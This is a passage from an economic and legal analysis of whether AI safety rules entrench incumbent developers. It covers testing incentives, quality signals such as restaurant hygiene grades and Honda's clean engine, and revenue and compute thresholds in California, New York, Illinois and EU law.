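| Only A tests | 25 | 25 |
| Only B tests | 125 | 45 |
| Neither tests | 70 | −10 |

Without a rule, A earns $45 million more by skipping the tests, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so neither tests and each earns $70 million, when each would have earned $80 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

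The fine makes testing the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. Both now test, nobody pays the fine, and each earns $10 million more than before. Any fine above $45 million would work if the regulator caught every violation. If it caught only one in three, the fine would have to exceed $135 million, which would do little to deter a developer with only $50 million in assets.

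If the fine applied only to A, A would test and B would not, and A's profit would fall from $70 million to $25 million. A careful developer would therefore have good reason to ask for a rule that also covered its rivals, as Anthropic has done.

A common rule doesn't help every firm it covers. In this example, a developer gains only if testing costs it less than $30 million. If B were a newcomer that had to spend $50 million on testing because it had no safety staff, its profit would fall from $70 million to $50 million, while A's would still rise to $80 million.

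The dilemma would disappear if enough customers preferred tested models, but customers won't pay more for testing if they can't tell which developers have done it.

### Proving quality to strangers

George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. His main example was used cars. Buyers who might be getting a bad car offer only what an average car is worth to them, which is too low for the owners of good cars. As those owners withdraw, the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

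The same could happen to careful but unknown AI developers. Suppose a hospital would pay $100 a year per user for a model it knew to be safe and $40 for a careless one. If half of the unknown developers are careful but the hospital can't tell which, it might offer $70. A safe model costs $80 to supply, so the careful developers give up, and the hospital learns to offer the rest $40. An incumbent with a record the hospital trusts can still charge $100, without competition from careful newcomers.

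A reliable test would change that. If an independent evaluator charged $1 million for the test and the hospital trusted the result, a careful newcomer could also charge $100 and earn $20 per user. It would recover the cost of the test once it had 50,000 users. A careless developer would gain nothing by paying for a test it would fail.

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland examined a stricter remedy, a minimum standard that every seller must meet. Removing the worst products can raise the price buyers will pay for the rest and bring better sellers back. This works best when buyers care a great deal about quality and sellers can improve it cheaply. The drawback is that buyers who would have been happy with a cheap, mediocre product can no longer get one.

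Leland warned that producers who set their own standard might set it too high or too low, and thought too high was more likely. A high standard removes competitors and so raises prices, which benefits the remaining producers but hurts customers. This is a reason to worry about the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A voluntary certificate is less dangerous to newcomers than a minimum standard, because a company without one can still sell to anyone willing to take the risk.

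### Restaurants and hotels

Akerlof pointed out that chains are another answer to the problem. A traveller who knows nothing about the restaurants in a strange town may at least recognise a chain's name. If better information makes the name less important, independent businesses should gain on the chains.

Los Angeles County provided a test of this in January 1998, when it began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to display in the window. Inspectors had long scored restaurants out of 100, but customers rarely saw the results. The county introduced the grades, with an A for a score of 90 or more, after a television station secretly filmed dirty kitchens. Jin and Leslie examined 127,111 inspections of about 24,000 restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998 in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*.

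| Average hygiene score | Before grades | After grades |
|---|---|---|
| All restaurants | 76.8 | 89.6 |
| Chain restaurants owned by the company | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Chain restaurants run by franchisees | 81.8 | 92.9 |
| Burger King, owned by the company | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| Burger King, run by franchisees | 82.1 | 94.1 |

Before restaurants displayed grades in their windows, chains scored about 3.7 points higher than similar independents in the same city. Afterwards, independents improved by about 3.9 points more than chains did, though chains still had slightly higher average scores.

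Chains may have found it cheaper to keep their kitchens clean, but the difference between franchised and company-owned branches suggests that reputation mattered too. A customer who gets sick at one Burger King may avoid them all, so the company has a strong reason to keep its own branches clean. A franchisee bears only part of that loss and can rely on the good name of the other branches. Franchised branches were dirtier than company-owned ones before 1998, and the difference vanished when each branch had to show its own grade.

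Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that customer demand also became sensitive to hygiene. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) reported that sales rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A grade and fell 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie conclude that the grades reduced whatever competitive advantage chains got from their reputation, though they did not measure profits or how many independent restaurants opened.

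The evidence that the grades protected people's health is much weaker. The 2003 paper credited them with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the grades were introduced. Admissions then fell across the region, and the original method produced the same apparent effect in counties that had not changed their grading. The 2018 paper did not re-examine the findings about hygiene scores or demand.

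Letter grades also tempt people to cheat. A restaurant with 89 points gets a B, so an inspector who overlooks one small violation can raise the grade to an A. Makofske (2020) points out in *Mandatory disclosure, letter-grade systems, and corruption* that this creates a much stronger incentive to manipulate scores near the cutoffs than publishing the numerical score would.

Online reviews had a similar effect on hotels. Hollenbeck (2018), in *Online Reputation Mechanisms and the Decreasing Value of Chain Affiliation*, combined tax records for 5,265 Texas hotels with about 1.5 million reviews. In 2000, a chain hotel earned 31.8% more than an otherwise identical independent. By 2015 the difference had fallen to 19.3%. It fell most among low-quality hotels and in small towns, where travellers had most reason to worry about a poor stay.

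Many other things changed in the hotel business over those 15 years, but more detailed evidence also points to the reviews. Independent hotels earned more as their reviews became longer, more numerous and more recent, while chain hotels did not. Hollenbeck got similar results from two changes in TripAdvisor's review policies, which changed how much information travelers had for reasons unrelated to any one hotel.

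AI users can review a model's writing or code in much the same way. They are less able to judge whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, so reviews could not replace expert tests for the most serious dangers. Those tests would also cost more than the Los Angeles grades, which added little expense beyond the cards because the county was already inspecting every restaurant.

### Honda and the limits that Detroit called impossible

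The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new American cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler argued that this was impossible, according to *The CVCC Engine*, Honda's own history of how it met the limits.

Honda had made cars and trucks only since 1963. It could not match the range of models that Toyota and Nissan offered, according to *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980), a case study for the US Department of Transportation. Honda's managers thought a clean, economical engine was its best chance of catching up. In 1970 the company spent about $25 million on the project, more than Toyota or Nissan spent on all their pollution research.

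Most carmakers planned to clean the exhaust with a catalytic converter, but Honda changed how the fuel burned. A small chamber beside the spark plug received a rich mixture of fuel and air, which lit easily and ignited a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. The lean mixture burned slowly, which left less fuel unburned, and its lower peak temperature reduced nitrogen oxides.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested cars with the engine in December 1972.

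| Grams per mile | Low-mileage car | High-mileage car | Limit for 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unburned fuel | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1.96 | 2.57 | 3.4 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.81 | 0.98 | 3.1 |

Honda's engine was the first to pass. Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported that Honda immediately told the agency it no longer wanted the one-year postponement that most other carmakers were still seeking.

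Engineers in Detroit replied that the engine used 25% more fuel and would not work in large American cars. Honda then fitted its system to the V-8 engine of a Chevrolet Impala, which met the 1975 limits and used slightly less fuel than before. Toyota, Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu all bought licences. In 1973 the president of General Motors said his company had been interested in ordering 400,000 engines, but Honda replied that it had neither the interest nor the capacity.

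The engine went on sale in Honda's Civic in Japan at the end of 1973 and in the United States for the 1975 model year. Honda more than tripled its production of passenger cars between 1972 and 1977, and became the fourth-largest seller of imported cars in America. The limits were only part of the reason, since fuel prices had soared after the 1973 oil crisis and the EPA rated the new Civic the most economical of about 300 models.

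Honda was also an unusual newcomer because it was already the world's largest motorcycle maker, with engineers and money that a start-up would lack. Its success shows that a strict standard can create an opening for a newcomer, but only if the newcomer has the resources to meet the standard.

When the government postponed the limits, it reduced the reward for meeting them on time. The EPA gave carmakers another year in 1973, and Congress later allowed them more. According to the EPA, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, most of them with an advanced catalytic converter. The delays gave incumbents time to perfect a different solution. A government that regularly postpones its deadlines gives newcomers less reason to invest in meeting them.

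Sometimes a delay is justified. In 1990, California ordered carmakers to begin selling zero-emission cars, but it had to scale the rule back when carmakers could not build them at a reasonable price, according to the National Academies.

The 1970 law helped Honda partly because it set limits on pollution and left the method to the carmakers. If Congress had required a catalytic converter in every car, Honda's cleaner engine would have been worth much less. An AI law could require a model to resist misuse without specifying how its developer must train it. Such a law would be harder to enforce than a pollution limit. An inspector can measure grams of carbon monoxide, but nobody has an equally good measure of how likely a model is to deceive its users.

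### What a lesser-known AI developer could gain

A bank choosing an AI supplier might stick to well-known names, as many websites did with their technology suppliers after the GDPR took effect. If an independent evaluator had attacked a little-known developer's model and found it as hard to misuse as Claude or Gemini, the bank would have a better reason to consider that developer.

Shared test methods would make such results comparable and save repeated work. If 50 banks each asked a developer to complete a different $20,000 set of checks, the developer would spend $1 million. A single test that all 50 accepted might cost $200,000. The saving would hardly matter to OpenAI, but it could determine whether a start-up with a few million dollars in sales approached banks at all.

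Published safety frameworks help in a more limited way. A newcomer can study the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before writing its own, and customers can see what the newcomer has promised. But a careless developer can copy the same promises with little effort, so a framework proves little until someone checks that the company follows it.

Good information would also expose careless newcomers. Mistral, which came last in the AI Safety Index, would presumably lose customers if buyers took grades like these seriously.

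There is little direct evidence from AI sales. The nearest precedent is software security, where business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report. For this report, an outside accountant examines how the supplier protects customers' data. A start-up without one may never get a sales meeting. Buyers therefore use outside assessments to decide which suppliers to consider, but this doesn't show that the assessments move sales from large suppliers to small ones. A start-up that has to pay for a report may see it as one more barrier.

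AI has a similar certificate, based on the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic both have it, so a small developer that earned it could say it had met the same requirements. But the standard covers how a company manages AI, and a well-managed company can still release a model that is easy to misuse. To find out whether certificates of any kind help newcomers, researchers could compare the contracts that large and small developers won before and after certification, much as Jin and Leslie compared chains with independents.

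### Who should have to meet the standard

Many companies build their products on another company's AI model, so a government can apply a standard to the model, the finished product or both. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares these options in a mathematical model with one developer and several identical companies that compete for customers. The companies might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give wrong advice about cancelling a booking.

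The travel agencies bear the cost of those mistakes. Both the agencies and the developer can reduce the number of mistakes by paying for more safety training. The developer first decides how much to spend, then bargains with each agency over its fee. The agencies then decide how much to spend on safety themselves and how much to sell.

Competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and can take sales from the others. This helps that agency more than it helps the group. The developer may spend too little, because its work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone.

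In the model, each agency has a target level of safety and adds whatever the developer hasn't provided. The figures below are invented but follow Tsoy's formulas. Each agency wants 100 units of safety, and the developer would provide 40 without a rule.

| Rule | Developer provides | Each agency adds | Total safety of each product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Products must reach 80 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
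| Products must reach 150 | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Developer must provide 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Developer must provide 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

A minimum standard never lowers total safety in this model, although it may have no effect. In an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, weak regulation could make products less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

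When the developer has to provide 70 units, each product is no safer than before, but the industry can be better off. The developer's extra 30 units replace 30 units of work at each agency, or 150 units in total if there are five agencies. Tsoy finds that a moderate rule of this kind raises both the industry's profit and economic welfare.

Requiring products to reach 150 units is more likely to reduce profit and welfare, because competition may already have pushed the agencies to spend more than was best for the industry. If a standard is strict enough, agencies may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market. Larger fines for accidents also raise safety spending and reduce profit. Subsidies for safety work raise both, but taxpayers fund them.

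The model's main measure of welfare adds up profits and the value customers get from the products. It leaves out the harm accidents do to customers, so it understates the case for strict rules. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and does not cover catastrophes.

Because all the agencies in the model are identical, it cannot show whether a rule favours incumbents over newcomers. But duplicated safety work probably burdens small companies most, so they would gain the most if the developer did it once for everyone. The developer would bear more of the cost, so a rule on AI models could help newcomers that build products but hinder those that train models.

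### When the standard measures paperwork

As Burnat and Davidson's example showed, an AI supplier can meet the visible requirements and still take too few precautions. Their model explains why this can be the supplier's most profitable choice. The supplier decides how open to be to inspection and how much to spend on precautions. Customers insist on a minimum level of openness, such as a set of safety documents, before they buy.

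The supplier provides only that minimum, because providing more would cost money and make its failures easier to catch. Once a customer has built its work around the product, switching is expensive, so the customer gains less from finding faults and checks less often. The supplier then has less reason to prevent faults.

Demanding more documents helps somewhat, because they give regulators more evidence. If customers can't switch at all, the supplier's precautions in the worked example equal

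1 − e^(−t)

where t is the required openness, on a scale from 0 to 1. The example sets t at 0.2, which leads to precautions of 0.18, far below the ideal of 0.60. Doubling the requirement raises precautions to 0.33. To reach 0.60 through documents alone, customers would have to demand openness of about 0.92, which is close to letting inspectors see everything. Independent audits can achieve 0.60 without any increase in the documents, however hard it is to switch.

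The model has only one supplier, so it doesn't show whether a careful firm would beat one that was good at paperwork. But the risk to newcomers is fairly clear. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a careful start-up with ten employees and a careless incumbent with 50 compliance staff. The incumbent will probably win if the hospital judges them by their documents, but the start-up has a much better chance if the hospital tests how their products behave. A certificate that a careless firm can earn as easily as a careful one does nothing to solve Akerlof's problem, and it may make the problem worse by persuading buyers they no longer need to check.

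Audits can also become paperwork. Burnat and Davidson note that an auditor and its client may both benefit from looking rigorous, especially if the client chooses what the auditor sees. The EU's AI Act lets suppliers of some high-risk systems assess their own compliance, but for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Office can demand information and carry out its own evaluations. Keeping a test's questions secret also makes the test harder to game.

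In the worked example, making it easier to switch suppliers raises precautions from 0.23 to 0.33, because customers who can leave have more reason to look for faults. Common interfaces and the right to take data and customised settings to another supplier would both make switching easier, which would also help newcomers win customers.

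## How size thresholds and exemptions change the balance

A safety law can't hold back newcomers it doesn't cover, so lawmakers who want to spare small firms set a threshold of revenue, staff or computing power at which a rule begins to apply. How well this works depends on what the threshold measures.

### What to measure

| Test | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 10²⁶ operations in three American states | Ability and cost per operation change |
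| Revenue | $500 million a year in the same states | Misses rich developers with little to sell |
| Staff | 50 employees in French labour law | A small team can train a powerful model |
| Spending | $100 million of computing in SB 1047 | Outsiders can't easily check it |
| Measured capability | The EU's comparison with the most advanced models | Someone has to pay for tests before anyone knows who is exempt |

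A developer can work out before training begins whether a planned run will exceed a limit on computing power. Reaching a limit of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100 chips takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. That limit is fairly arbitrary. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) finds no strong technical basis for it. The Biden administration first used it in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it.

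Revenue better indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but some AI companies raise money long before they sell anything. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product. Anthropic's proposed federal framework deals with this by also covering developers that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Exemptions based on staff numbers work better in laws about how businesses use AI than in laws about the most capable models. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for example, excused some businesses with fewer than 50 employees from part of its paperwork.

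### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers would have needed a way to shut their models down, and the state could have sued over serious harm. The bill would also have required outside audits and tied some fines to the cost of a model's computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The fine for a first violation that caused serious harm could have reached 10% of that cost, or $10 million for a $100 million model.

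Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a related complaint that fixed thresholds would become outdated and miss smaller models trained more efficiently.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the $100 million test with one based on revenue. It mainly requires disclosure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them, and that it lost provisions on safety and liability. SB 53 was therefore easier on newcomers than SB 1047, but also easier on OpenAI and Google.

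### What the three state laws require

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of any company that controls it or that it controls.

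Every frontier developer must:

- publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions
- report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone
- avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, which means risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

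Only large frontier developers must write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and regularly report to the state on dangers from models they use internally. A company with $400 million in revenue that released a model as powerful as Anthropic's would have to disclose which languages the model supports, but not whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

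The fines in SB 53 also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the act sets no fine for it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap in its main penalties.

New York and Illinois copied both of California's tests. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws in detail.

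| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
| Large developers file with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
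| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A $3 million fine is 0.6% of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 0.006% for one the size of OpenAI. New York and Illinois will also charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws. New York's act calls the shares "pro rata" but doesn't define the basis for dividing them. Equal shares would take the largest percentage of revenue from the smallest company covered, while shares based on revenue would take the same percentage from every company.

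The Illinois audit is the biggest new duty. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on what it finds. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors rarely know much about AI safety and AI safety researchers rarely have experience of formal audits. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after 2027 gets 90 days before the audit duty begins, while the established developers have had since July 2026 to find an auditor.

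The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an October report on the three laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The endorsement carries some weight because it comes from a critic of New York's 2025 bill, but it is support for disclosure, and the Illinois audit goes further.

### The European rules

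The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that can generate text, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the American limit. Its developer must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and follow the Act's rules on copyright and training data.

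The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Center for Data Innovation explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

What developers must report is less certain, and unclear duties favour companies with more lawyers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software library service. The institute thinks doubts about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. However, OpenAI's lawyers may have concluded that it had nothing to report.

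The EU helps smaller firms mostly by making the same duties cheaper to meet. Companies with fewer than 250 staff and modest revenue or assets can use simpler documents, get priority access to supervised test programmes and pay lower fees for some assessments. In 2026 the EU extended several of these benefits to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either revenue of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million, so a company that outgrows the first category no longer loses all its help at once.

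Most of these reliefs are for companies that sell AI products such as hiring software. For many violations involving such products, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is whichever is lower. A small company with €2 million in revenue would risk at most €60,000. The act did not include the same relief in its fines for general-purpose models, so a model developer of that size could in theory face a €15 million fine, although the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

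The Commission's guidelines protect start-ups that adapt existing models. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

### Who is covered

No state has published a list of covered developers, though New York must publish the names of those that file with it. In May 2026, Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* named models from seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Its list describes the industry and does not apply a legal test.

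The five American companies on that list almost certainly count as large frontier developers. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ operations, in February 2025, and the law adds the revenue of xAI's parent, SpaceX, to xAI's own. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba have far more than $500 million in revenue, so whether they qualify depends on how much computing their biggest models used, which companies often keep secret. The strictest state duties probably cover between five and ten companies.

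The revenue test is based on the previous year's sales, which favours fast-growing newcomers. Zhipu's 2025 sales were low enough to exempt it from the large developers' duties throughout 2026, however powerful its models. If its sales stayed at their August rate of $1.6 billion a year, Zhipu would take in more than $500 million in the last four months of 2026 alone and would meet the revenue test in 2027.

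### The incentive to stay below the line

A threshold can make growth unprofitable over a range of revenue. For example, a firm that earns 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales might face compliance costs of $10 million a year once its revenue crosses $500 million.

| Revenue ($ million) | Profit with no rule ($ million) | Profit with the rule ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 510 | 102 | 92 |
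| 550 | 110 | 100 |
| 600 | 120 | 110 |

The firm gains from growing past the line only once its revenue exceeds $550 million. In general, the revenue it needs is

R = T + C/m

where T is the threshold, C the yearly cost of crossing it and m the profit margin. With a 5% margin, the firm would have to reach $700 million. If the cost were only $283,000, the high estimate for New York's 2025 bill at ordinary wages, a firm with a 20% margin would need just $501.4 million.

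Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied this incentive in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. A French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow stricter rules on mass layoffs. Far more firms had 49 employees than 50.

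The economists assumed that better-managed firms naturally grow larger, and calculated that the rules must cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour to produce the clustering they saw. For a firm with a €2 million payroll, that is about €46,000 a year. They estimated that the French economy lost 3.4% of GDP in total, because productive firms stayed too small and wages did not fall enough to keep everyone employed. The loss would have been 1.3% if wages could have adjusted freely.

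Some of the clustering may not have been real. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later found that it was strong in firms' self-reported staff numbers but nearly absent from payroll records. Some firms had apparently passed 50 employees without reporting it. That would make the economic loss smaller but the enforcement problem larger.

AI companies are unlikely to cluster below $500 million in revenue. At Zhipu's average growth rate between January and August, a firm would grow from $500 million to $550 million in about a week, while a firm growing by 5% a year would take two years. Investors also reward growth. If they value a developer at 20 times its revenue, another $50 million in sales adds $1 billion to its value, far more than a $10 million cost takes away.

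The limit on computing power is easier to stay under because a developer chooses the size of a training run. Stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would hardly affect the model's quality.

A threshold based on revenue can also encourage takeovers. A start-up with $490 million in sales would have to build a compliance department as it grew past the threshold, while Google already has one. The start-up is therefore worth slightly more to Google than to its founders, and a sale would remove a competitor. A company can't avoid the law by splitting in two, because the revenue of companies under common control counts together.

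Lawmakers can reduce the jump in cost at the threshold by phasing it in. If the firm in the example paid 10 cents for each dollar of revenue above $500 million until it reached the full $10 million at $600 million, it would keep at least 10 cents of profit from every extra dollar. A fee is easy to phase in this way. A safety framework can't be introduced gradually like a fee, but a law could require the framework at $500 million and the audit only at $1 billion.

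### Limits that go out of date

A fixed computing threshold can become too strict and too lax at the same time. If computing prices fell by 30% a year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $140 million today would cost about $34 million in four years, so the threshold would cover developers with much less money. If better methods also halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ models would by then need only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵.

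Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Some of those models will be well behind the frontier, but their developers will have the same basic duties as the leading companies. The revenue test limits the burden on smaller developers, because the expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in sales.

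A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a bigger one. New York's 2025 bill covered some distilled models, but the 2026 amendments dropped them. The limit also leaves out much of the computing done by models that reason at length before answering, because it happens when people use them.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The European Commission can change its limit itself. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the government's AI testing centre to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

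That would aim the law at the right models, but a start-up would find it harder to predict whether it was covered. It might spend $20 million on training and then discover that the model was good enough at hacking to trigger new duties. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider this problem and to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. A threshold based on computing power is easier for developers to apply in advance than for outsiders to verify, because outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing a developer used.

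### When small developers are dangerous

The California legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it also acknowledged in its findings that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further laws may then be needed. Those risks may come soon, since open-weight models match the leading models' hacking abilities after about six or seven months.

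An exemption for small developers makes the most sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer has only ten customers, because just one of them could use it to do serious harm.

New companies also tend to have the least experience running safety tests. A revenue threshold exempts them in their early years, along with companies that use a powerful model internally but sell very little.

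### How exempt firms still feel the law

Large customers can impose duties that the law does not. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* advises that most New York businesses won't be regulated directly but may still be affected when customers vet their suppliers. A bank that reads OpenAI's safety framework may start asking every AI supplier for one. For a start-up that needs the contract, that request is nearly as binding as a statute, and it has no exemption for companies with low revenue. It may even be stricter, because the bank can choose another supplier without having to prove a violation, as a regulator must.

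No one seems to have measured how often this happens. Customers would probably ask for some evidence of safety even without a law, as they already do for data security, so the law would cause only part of the burden.

Start-ups also have to find out whether they are exempt. If a lawyer charges $3,000 a year to check one state's law, checking three states costs $9,000 and checking all 50 would cost $150,000. A company with $5 million in annual sales would spend 3% of its revenue on checking all 50, even if every state exempted it. If all the states used the same definitions, the company could pay for just one check.

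### The start-ups' case

Several founders made this complaint at a roundtable in New York on 3 June 2026, according to Axios. Josh Schwartz, who runs the start-up Phaselaw, said it was becoming "nearly impossible" to comply with every privacy law that applied to a company. John Dearie, president of the Center for American Entrepreneurship, called a patchwork of 50 state standards confusing and dangerous. Dmitri Mirakyan, a co-founder of Creed, said he saw people "trying to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry". Mehdi Jamei of Veris AI said start-ups should get new models before the public does, because otherwise large companies with early access would pull further ahead.

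The American Innovators Network sponsored the event. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator helped found the group, which lobbies for what it calls "little tech", so the discussion was not a random sample of founders' opinions. The founders may still be right about their own legal bills.

But frontier safety laws do not explain those bills well. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. That describes nearly every AI start-up. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three state laws are nearly identical and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach called "reverse federalism".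 Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards.

The founders have a stronger case against other laws. Schwartz was talking about privacy. Colorado, Illinois and California also have rules on automated decisions about people, for example in hiring. These rules apply to how a business uses AI, regardless of who trained the model. A start-up selling hiring software in all three states faces three different sets of rules.

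The frontier laws could also diverge. Illinois has already added audits, and California's November recommendations include standards for all AI companies, which would reduce or end the exemption there. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that California and Illinois stop their cities from adding local rules on frontier AI, but New York's law doesn't address this. Differences between countries are already larger. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's strictest duties but none of the three states' frontier laws.

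### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress has not passed such a law for AI, so the state laws stand. The main attempts to override them have come from the executive branch, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026):

- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.
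- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's.

The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Legal threats can therefore change state laws without a court decision, but the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois remain in place.

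Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its pre-emption was so sweeping.

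Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Democrats take over the House in January, and the bill is being rewritten along those lines.

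Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, argues that a federal law must replace state laws because a patchwork of them is costly and confusing. A federal floor would leave stricter state laws in place, so companies would still have to check each state's rules, and someone would have to decide which rules count as stricter.

The FRONTIER Act would do little for the founders at the roundtable under either approach. It keeps state rules for businesses that use AI, which are the rules most start-ups face, so a start-up seeking relief from 50 sets of rules on hiring software would need a different bill. The savings would go to the companies that all three frontier laws cover, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

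### Less entrenchment, less supervision

The thresholds badly weaken the claim that current American frontier laws protect incumbents. A newcomer can reach $500 million in revenue before the expensive duties apply. Even if compliance then cost $10 million, that would be at most 2% of its revenue.

The same thresholds exempt developers that may need supervision. Raising the revenue line from $500 million to $5 billion would exempt more challengers, but also companies with enough money to train dangerous models. Lowering it to $50 million would cover more of those models but put the burden back on newcomers. Any revenue threshold involves this trade-off, because revenue measures a company's ability to pay rather than its model's capabilities.

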